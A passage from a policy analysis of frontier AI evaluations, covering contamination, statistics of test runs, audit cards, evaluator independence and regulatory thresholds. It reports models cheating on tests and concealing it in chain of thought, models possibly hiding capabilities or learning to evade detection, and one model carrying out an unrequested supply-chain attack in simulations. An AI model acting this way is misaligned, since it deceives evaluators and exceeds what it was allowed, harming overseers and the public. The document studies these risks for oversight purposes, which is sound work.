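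METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests mostly on evidence other than METR's own test. An official who quotes only "11.3 hours" would misrepresent what METR knew. Suppliers should follow METR's example and report the score under each defensible treatment.

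Asking the model whether it cheated can't replace reading the records. The AI Security Institute found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their chain of thought.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. To check SWE-bench Verified for contamination, OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each of the three could recall the original fix or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. For one problem, Google's model did so when given only the identification number.

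Contamination and faulty questions can make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden checks required a setting that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's chain of thought showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

Contamination in a capability test usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which can cause a false alarm. Contamination in a test of safeguards or behaviour is more harmful because it makes a model look safer than it is.

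An official can ask for separate scores on public and private tasks. When METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons using only its private tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Contamination, where a model has trained on the public tasks, could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most of the gap came from a few research problems of a kind that Opus 4.6 does well on elsewhere, and METR suspects that the gap shows how much a small number of tasks can affect the result. An official should therefore investigate a difference between public and private scores but not treat it as proof of contamination.

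Keeping the test questions secret is the better protection. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform does this, but it is starting with image analysis, according to Bordoloi (2026) in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. It therefore doesn't yet help a regulator who is worried about weapons or hacking.

### Counting runs and tasks

In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the AI Security Institute reported. The best single estimate of its success rate is 30 per cent, but ten attempts leave a great deal of room for luck. If p is the true rate, the chance of exactly k successes in ten runs is

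P(k) = C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of ten. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, which is about 7 per cent. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would be that unlikely, about 65 per cent. At the lower rate an attacker would need 15 attempts on average to get one success, and at the upper rate fewer than two. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side of 30 would take roughly 80 runs.

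A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same network in six of its ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. Mythos may well be better at hacking, but twenty runs are too few to establish it. If two equally capable models had nine successes between them in ten runs each, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time.

How much this matters depends on the question. Three verified successes are enough to show that GPT-5.5 can take over such a network, whatever the exact rate. The uncertainty is a much bigger problem when a model has never succeeded. The highest rate p that n clean runs leave open, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one at which a tester would see no successes only 5 per cent of the time:

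p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs with no success | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that fails ten times in a row could therefore still succeed about once in four attempts. To exclude a rate of 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 clean runs, since

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If one run goes wrong, the tester needs 473 runs. The tester should choose the number of runs and permitted failures in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the figures look good will eventually get the answer they want. The same table applies when a reviewer checks the test questions. If the reviewer finds no faults in 30 randomly chosen questions, almost a tenth of the whole test could still be faulty.

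These calculations treat every run as independent, and runs of the same task are not. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. If a test has m runs of each task, N runs in total, and a correlation r between runs of the same task, the effective number of runs is

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 20 tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 200 runs provide about as much information as 36 independent runs. After a few runs of each task, a tester learns more from a new task than from repeating an old one. Similarly, if the 299 clean runs all use one scenario, they rule out a 1 per cent rate in that scenario but are much weaker evidence about others.

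METR's intervals allow for both the choice of tasks and luck in each attempt. The choice of tasks can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and METR considers it the largest source of uncertainty. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell. METR has since doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer to 31, which cut the upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate (METR, 2026). But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest, and it has found that a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

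Many evaluators don't report an interval. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide by NIST staff (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), shows how to use an explicit statistical model to separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is. An official without a statistician can start by asking for the result of every run on every task.

### Reproducing the result

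The easiest way to reproduce a result is to redo the calculation from the original data. METR publishes the analysis code and raw data needed to do this, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves and so made every model's curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty reduced the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less.

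When METR analysed the same data in other reasonable ways, Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 per cent horizon by a factor of two. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which raised the estimate for long tasks.

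Most of the alternatives stayed within METR's published intervals, which are wide, so the correction doesn't discredit the measurements. Officials should use the interval and distrust any conclusion that would change if the central figure moved by a third.

Redoing the calculation won't reveal a mistake in how the testers ran the model. To find one, another team has to rerun the test on the same version of the model. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, weeks after the earlier version had failed. Anyone who tried to reproduce the first result on the newer version would have got a different answer, although nobody had made a mistake. Reports should identify the exact version tested, and the developer should keep it available for as long as a regulator relies on the result.

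A test result is easier to check when anyone can download the model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it and its American counterpart had jointly assessed the hacking ability of one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it weaker than the leading closed American models. Another government could download Kimi K3 and check this finding without asking anyone's permission.

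The strongest confirmation of a test result comes from a different test of the same danger, written by people who did not see the first test. If two teams use the same faulty questions, they will get the same wrong answer.

### What evaluation reports leave out

An official can make these checks only if the supplier reports the necessary details, and many suppliers don't. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems for how thoroughly they covered the information a reader needs. The reports dated from 2023 to early 2025 and came from developers, public institutes and outside evaluators.

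| Information | Reports that gave at least some of it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions behind the test | 12 |
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access to the model, computing or time | 7 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, contracts or conflicts of interest | 3 |
| When the result would go out of date | 0 |

Even the three reports that discussed selection or contracts mostly described the people who provided human baselines, not the evaluators. The missing information about access is a more serious problem for judging a negative result, because a reader who doesn't know the budget, the time or the safeguards in place can't tell whether the model lacked a dangerous capability or the test failed to find it.

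Staufer and colleagues propose an audit card, a standard form on which evaluators state who did the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators must also justify their choices and state their assumptions, the limitations of their work, and the conditions under which the result expires, such as further training of the model or a new use for it.

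The study measured how much the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were, and its three-point scale captures little detail. The study also predates AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which several evaluators now publish their testing conditions and conflicts of interest. But Conrad Stosz, who chairs the evaluators' industry group, told NPR this autumn that transparency is still "quite poor overall".

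Official rules have been little help. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for evaluators to disclose matters such as their selection and payment, and two called for them to disclose their access and resources. A public body can make a completed card a condition of payment without waiting for better rules. Small evaluators will complain about the extra work, with some justification when they have four days to test a model, but they already know most of the answers. False cards are a harder problem, so the official should check a few entries against the records.

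### Why a clean result proves less

One genuine success shows that a model can do something. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the budget was too small, the questions were faulty, the runs were too few or the model held back. The value of a result that shows no danger therefore depends on how likely the test was to detect the danger if it existed.

As an illustration, assume that officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. Their test detects half of all dangerous models and wrongly raises the alarm for 5 per cent of safe ones. If the test raises the alarm, the chance of danger jumps to

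0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 71%

If the test finds nothing, the chance falls only to

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 12%

If a test detected 95 per cent of dangerous models, the same clean result would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1 per cent. But suppliers rarely know what share of dangerous models their test would detect.

Testers can partly check whether a test would detect a dangerous ability by trying it on a model that has the ability. Laboratories do the same with a positive control, a sample that ought to give a positive result. Testers could train a model to do well at a harmless skill of similar difficulty, instruct it to hide the skill, and see whether their methods bring it out. If they don't, failing to find a dangerous ability in a new model is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

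A clean result is also more trustworthy if the score stopped rising well before the budget ran out, if the model failed easier versions of the task too, and if the records show that it failed for lack of skill. Without the records from Cooling Tower, no one would have known that the model had failed at the wrong part of the test.

Knowledge from outside the test can also help. In its 2025 review of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the model a low-risk step from its predecessors for the threats it considered. It based this partly on the model's time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes, and partly on its finding that OpenAI had not changed the model's design, training or tools in ways that mattered for those threats. This argument is stronger than one based on the score alone, but it no longer holds when a developer changes its training methods, and outsiders have to rely on the developer to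 report such a change.

Test results that show little bad behaviour are the hardest to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to spot, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, since training could have taught it to avoid detection. To distinguish such a model from one that really behaves well, it said, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide. A developer could fairly ask what evidence would satisfy METR if both bad and good behaviour are grounds for concern. The best answer is evidence about how the good behaviour arose during training.

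### Certificates of safety

Some researchers conclude that no current method could support certifying a model as safe. *Under the radar?* (2024), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on interviews with 16 experts and a literature review. It found that evaluations alone can't establish whether a model is safe for people in real conditions. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use, and a customer who trains the model further may undo its protections.

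The institute argues that AI differs from aircraft and medicines, which governments certify without testing every flight or patient, because those industries have strong theories that justify applying a test result to new conditions. An engineer knows why a wing that bears a certain load in a laboratory will bear it in the air. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a large AI model will behave in a situation that the testers did not try, even though models have changed a great deal in the two years since the study. Anka Reuel of Stanford, one of the researchers behind the audit card, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

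Evaluators reply that tests can still find danger. Stosz told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview gave governments specific warning of what the model could do to a company network, and that warning didn't depend on showing that any other model was safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts much of this. It ranks exploring risks as the most workable official use of evaluations at present, investigating a particular model or company second, and licensing last.

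*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by a programmer who wrote tasks for METR, criticises METR's study and is sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe. But it expresses sympathy for the view that those who call a system safe need airtight proof, while their opponents need only raise a reasonable doubt. By that standard, current tests can often raise reasonable doubt about a system's safety, but they can't prove that it is safe.

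Officials can still ask a supplier to certify a negative result, provided the claim is narrow. The supplier could certify that a named version of a model, with its safeguards off and 100 million tokens per run, failed to carry out a particular attack in all 299 runs, and that the statement expires if anyone trains the model further. A regulator can check every part of that statement, and a competitor with a bigger budget can show that it is out of date.

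## Keeping evaluators independent of the companies they test

An official can rerun a test and check its questions, but evaluators also make choices that are hard to check afterwards, such as which danger to look into, when to stop trying to bring out a model's best performance, and how strongly to word a finding. An evaluator that needs something from a developer may make each of these choices slightly in the developer's favour without writing anything false. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure. By that definition, an evaluator that takes no money can still lack independence.

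### Payment by the tested company

Anthropic said the importance and urgency of the work justified paying Accenture's Faculty directly, but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, CNBC reports. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and Transluce and its staff are taking none for their six weeks inside OpenAI, starting in early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

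A paid evaluator that wants to keep a developer as a customer is more likely to accept a small computing budget, draw a vague conclusion or mention a serious weakness only in an appendix than to invent a score, which would be rare. An official can look for this by comparing the evaluator's paid reports with other groups' unpaid reports on the same models, and by asking which evaluators the developer has stopped hiring.

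People who want to change how evaluators are funded often cite two financial scandals. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before the 2008 crash, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. In the other scandal, the energy company Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025).

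Enron's case is relevant to evaluators that also sell other products or services, such as Accenture, which sells consulting, and Apollo Research, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Kalkar and colleagues would ban verification organisations from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Until such a rule exists, a regulator can ask an evaluator how much it earns in total from a developer, including from products and consulting.

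### Access to the next model

Evaluators who refuse payment still depend on the developer for future access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure and notes that financial auditors face it too, but that mandatory audits and standard terms give them some protection.

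Transluce's pilot at OpenAI should end in January, and the two organisations intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader access. They haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with the company over what it can access next. Transluce may well resist any pressure to soften the report, but readers can't tell how strong that pressure was.

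Evaluators paid with public money can still depend on the companies they test. The AI Office pays METR and SecureBio, but both rely on Anthropic for access to unpublished material. If either offended Anthropic while working for the AI Office, it could lose access it needs for its other work.

This pressure would mostly show in what a report leaves out. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Officials can compare such lists across evaluators and ask why one never requested anything difficult. The redaction rights described earlier make omissions harder to interpret because the developer may have removed a finding.

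Developers can also influence who does the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of an assessor's team, and that it has set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Transluce says OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out its sharpest critic. Evaluators should therefore publish how many people a developer rejected and the reasons it gave.

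### Free computing

METR accepts free use of developers' models, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. These gifts can be worth a lot. In one study, METR set a cap of $10,000 per run. At that price, 500 runs would cost $5 million, more than a third of all the contributions METR received in 2024.

Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as fully in control of its resources only if the provider can't withdraw them at will during the funded period. By this rule, a philanthropic grant gives full control, while a developer's credits give only partial control. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed a test but didn't control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Those teams had far less money than METR, so the finding may not apply as strongly to a well-funded evaluator.

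An evaluator short of credits might stop a test while the score is still rising, or skip the most expensive tests. An official could detect this by comparing the budgets the evaluator used for different developers' models. A public body could also give the evaluator money to buy computing at the normal price. This would protect the evaluator's budget, but it would still depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, since no one else can supply them.

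### Shares and jobs

Many people who know how to test frontier models used to work for the companies that make them, and may still own shares. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually can't sell their shares until after a certain period. An unfavourable report during that time could reduce the evaluator's own wealth. A careful report and a biased one may look alike, so an official can only guard against this bias by knowing who wrote the report and what they own.

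An evaluator may also hope to work for the developer or be acquired by it. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of independence, but an offer on this scale shows that a developer can pay far more for an evaluator's goodwill than for a single test.

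People also move from AI developers to evaluators. METR's founder, for example, once worked at OpenAI. Former employees can be excellent evaluators because they know which records exist and which questions a company would rather avoid, but they may also trust old colleagues too readily or bear a grudge. A regulator could ask an evaluator to list everyone who worked on a report and had been employed by the developer in the previous two years, and to update the regulator if anyone who worked on the report joins the developer within a year of publication. One such move proves nothing, but several from the same team would be a reason to have someone else review its reports.

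### Shared funders and a shared outlook

Many evaluators depend on the same small group of foundations and donors, some with links to the AI industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group, have substantial ties to the industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move back and forth. This influence need not favour the company being tested, since a donor with shares in one AI company might benefit from a harsh report on its rival.

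Shared beliefs can have a similar effect even when nobody gains financially. Evaluators who worry most about loss of control may test for it repeatedly and neglect fraud or harm to children. They may also interpret ambiguous behaviour as more sinister than other experts would. Kalkar and colleagues think plans for verification organisations focus too narrowly on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and want evaluators to examine everyday uses too. Their employers, which include an evaluation foundation and the company Humane Intelligence, might gain from this wider remit, but the criticism is reasonable.

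The clearest sign that evaluators share an outlook would be a topic that none of them covers. Agreement between two evaluators is also weaker evidence if they have the same funders and began from the same assumptions. An official can ask someone from another field, such as a fraud investigator or a hospital safety officer, to review which threats the evaluators chose to test for.

Evaluators can also become attached to their own earlier work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo's work inside OpenAI builds on their joint research, including tests of OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. That experience is a good reason to choose Apollo. But if Apollo now finds those methods inadequate, it may have to revise conclusions it reached with OpenAI, so another group should examine the evidence on them.

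### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, showed how contact with evaluators can put a company's employees at risk. Balesni and Korbak had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

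Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean it thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said he was told, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and had been unable to get IT staff to remove it. All three accounts appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

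Korbak wrote that talking to METR had been his job. He believed OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three dismissed researchers urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and said the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. Balesni wrote on X that colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, CNBC reports.

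Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts that the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

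OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders choose between these accounts. The company may have had good grounds that it can't disclose without harming the people involved. It may also have used a real but minor breach as an excuse. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR. That has not happened, but Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged the work agreed in November would be narrower than METR had proposed.

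Even if OpenAI is entirely right, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. KJZZ reports that METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It may have had a duty of confidentiality, but it also needed the company's cooperation, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Written rules on what employees may share would protect both them and the company. Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. The same protection should cover employees who speak to assessors.

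### The Gujarat trial

The most direct evidence about who should pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

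The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent technical staff repeat the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. According to the repeat measurements, the true share was 59 per cent, so the audits had revealed only about one violation in eight. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

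Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a scale that lets researchers combine different pollutants. The biggest polluters made most of the cuts. Better reports can change what companies do, at least where a regulator can punish them.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A government that pooled the money but skipped the repeat measurements would be trying something the trial didn't test. Brundage and colleagues say there is limited evidence on alternatives to having the audited company pay, and they don't recommend a particular model for AI.

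### How far the result applies to AI

The result applies most directly to evaluators that a developer chooses and pays, such as Faculty. It applies less to METR, which already refuses payment. Gujarat's auditors also had little reason to fear losing access, because the law required the plants to have an audit. An AI company can turn away an evaluator assigned by a public body unless a law obliges it to cooperate, so random assignment without such a law would leave much of the pressure on evaluators in place.

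A measurement at a chimney is also easier to repeat than an expert review of an AI company. A second team can rerun an automatic test on the same version of a model, but it can't easily repeat the judgement six people formed after months inside a company. To check that judgement, reviewers would need the original team's notes and the documents it saw. A public body could still recheck some parts, such as scores and quotations from records, and have a second expert judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

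How well random assignment keeps evaluators independent depends mostly on how many are qualified. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, including those in public institutes. If ten groups can do a job, each has a one-in-ten chance of being assigned the same developer next time, so it gains little by pleasing that developer. If only two can do it, the chance rises to one in two, and a conflict of interest at one leaves the other as the only choice.

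A shortage also weakens the threat of punishment. Suppose a lenient report would win an evaluator €500,000 of further work, and exposure would cost it €2 million in lost contracts. An evaluator that cared only about money would report honestly only if the chance of exposure were above

500,000 / 2,000,000 = 25%

If each recheck catches a false report half the time, the regulator has to recheck half of all reports. But a regulator with only one supplier for a biological test can't drop that supplier without losing the test. If the supplier expects to lose only €1 million if caught, the chance of exposure has to rise to 50 per cent, which means rechecking every report. A field with few evaluators therefore needs more rechecking but has fewer people to do it.

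There are also reasons to expect less cheating among AI evaluators than in Gujarat. METR and Transluce depend on donors who want reliable findings, and they publish work that competitors can criticise. Critics of AI evaluators have mostly objected to their incentives and working conditions, not to faked measurements. The Gujarat trial is a good reason to change who chooses and pays evaluators, but it is no basis for predicting that false reports on AI would also fall by 80 per cent.

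### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it mainly addresses | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure under AEF-1 | Hidden payments and working conditions | The incentives themselves | Paperwork |
| Limits on shares and job moves | Personal gain | The organisation's need for access and income | Fewer experienced recruits |
| Pooled fund | Payment by the tested company | The need for access | A levy and a body to run it |
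| Assignment by a public body | Developers choosing lenient evaluators | Shared outlook | Legal powers and enough evaluators |
| Federal clearinghouse | Choice and payment together | Companies that don't join | Legislation, staff and time |

Disclosure is the easiest of these measures to adopt and can start at once. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. According to Adan and colleagues, under the forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, evaluators should have adequate access, computing and time, and should control their methods and how their results are presented. Transluce will use the standard to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

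Under the standard's conflict-of-interest rules, Kalkar and colleagues explain, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. Bak-Coleman finds large gaps in these rules. He says the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also requires disclosure when a competitor owns an evaluator, but he notes that it doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling one. He adds that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To illustrate these gaps, he imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister, takes money from his father's charity and receives a job offer from the company halfway through the test.

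Adding questions about the past two years, job offers and donors' holdings would easily close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's objection that AEF-1 can't address evaluators' need for future access is harder to meet, because disclosing that dependence doesn't end it. Evaluators also wrote the standard for themselves, so a public body that uses it should add its own questions and check some of the answers.

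Banning evaluators from owning shares has a bigger drawback than requiring them to disclose the shares, because a ban can exclude the people who know a company best. Kalkar and colleagues describe a narrower rule that stops a person from evaluating one company but lets them evaluate others. This is a sensible compromise as long as the person's manager doesn't have the same conflict. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include such periods. Waiting a year before evaluating a former employer is a small burden if there is other work to do. But being barred from joining any developer for a year would make evaluation a less attractive career, and METR already struggles to recruit.

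A pooled fund would break the commercial link between a developer and its evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $100 billion would pay

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

That is more than three times what METR received in contributions in 2024, so a few such payments could support many evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, to start it, and contributors could stop paying into a voluntary fund after an unwelcome report.

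Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fee. They cite the American board that oversees company auditors, which collects fees from the companies being audited. In their plan, one body decides which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator assigns and pays them. Neither developers nor evaluators help govern it. Part of the money is reserved for repeating tests, and no funder or original evaluator can block a repeat. Their plan comes closest to the combination that worked in Gujarat, but it needs legislation.

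Brundage and colleagues point to insurers as another possible source of funding, because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. This works best for ordinary damage, because an insurer's loss stops at its policy limit. It therefore has little financial reason to pay for better evidence about catastrophes that would cause damage far above that limit.

A public body can also assign evaluators without creating a fund. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to pay for an independent review, and can either appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm choose. Adapting this to AI would cost the government little beyond the staff who choose the evaluators and read their reports. The government should appoint the evaluators itself, because a company that chooses its own can look for a lenient one.

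The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these ideas. Under its proposal, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect industry fees and assign audits neutrally. The clearinghouse would also help new auditing firms enter the market, which matters because neutral assignment requires several firms to choose from. The proposal responds partly to Supreme Court decisions that, in the authors' view, have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

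The proposal's weak point is that the fees would be opt-in. A careful company could join to gain public trust, but one with something to hide could stay out. Government could make participation a condition of selling AI to public agencies, in line with a proposal by Brundage and colleagues to include auditing in procurement. A company that can do without those sales could still stay out. A federal clearinghouse would also be exposed to the kind of political pressure that stopped the American testing centre from publishing its assessments. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators may need protection from political changes and government pay limits.

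Public bodies can improve their own contracts without waiting for these changes. The AI Office already pays its suppliers itself, so it could start by having a second organisation recheck some of their results. A tenth of an average lot's annual budget would pay for about €50,000 of this work. The Office should choose which results to recheck after the supplier has delivered them all, and the second organisation should not depend on the same developer for access.

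## Turning a test result into a regulatory decision

When UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, no British law determined what should happen next. No rule set a maximum acceptable rate, and the institute had no power to delay the model's release.

A test result has regulatory consequences only if a public body has prepared for it. The body needs a threshold before anyone runs the test. Whoever gets a result that crosses the threshold must have a duty to report it, or the body may never learn of it. The body also needs the legal power to act and a named official who is accountable for whether that power is used.

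Few governments have all of this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law, and almost all the evaluation bodies lacked the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so an official who learns that a model can plan a cyberattack often cannot act until someone carries one out. The study is a working paper and leaves out the United States, where legislators have been busiest this year.

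### Where to set the threshold

Suppose that 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 70 per cent of the dangerous models but also 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 70 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, and it passes 30 dangerous models and 855 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has about a 61 per cent chance of being dangerous (70 out of 115), and a model that passes has about a 3 per cent chance (30 out of 885).

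What the official should do with these figures depends on the cost of each mistake. Let R be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of holding back a safe one, and let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. On average, holding the model back is cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + R)

If releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as holding back a safe one, the official should hold back any model with more than about a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous. A model that fails the test has a 61 per cent chance and one that passes has a 3 per cent chance, so the official should follow the test result. If releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 2 per cent, and even a model that passed shouldn't be released without more evidence.

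This test can change the official's decision only if R is between about 0.64 (45/70) and 28.5 (855/30), so it is worth estimating R before paying for a test.

The costs also determine the score at which a system should be flagged as dangerous. The table shows three possible thresholds for the same test. The middle one comes from the example above, and the figures for the other two are invented.

| Score that raises the alarm | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Missed dangers per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models | Cheapest when R is |
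|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 1% | 60 | 9 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| Middle | 70% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 1.2 to 6.75 |
| Low | 90% | 20% | 10 | 180 | 6.75 to 72 |

If holding back a safe model for some months costs €100 million, and releasing a dangerous one costs €2 billion on average, R is 20. Over 1,000 models, mistakes at the middle threshold would cost

30 × €2 billion + 45 × €0.1 billion = €64.5 billion

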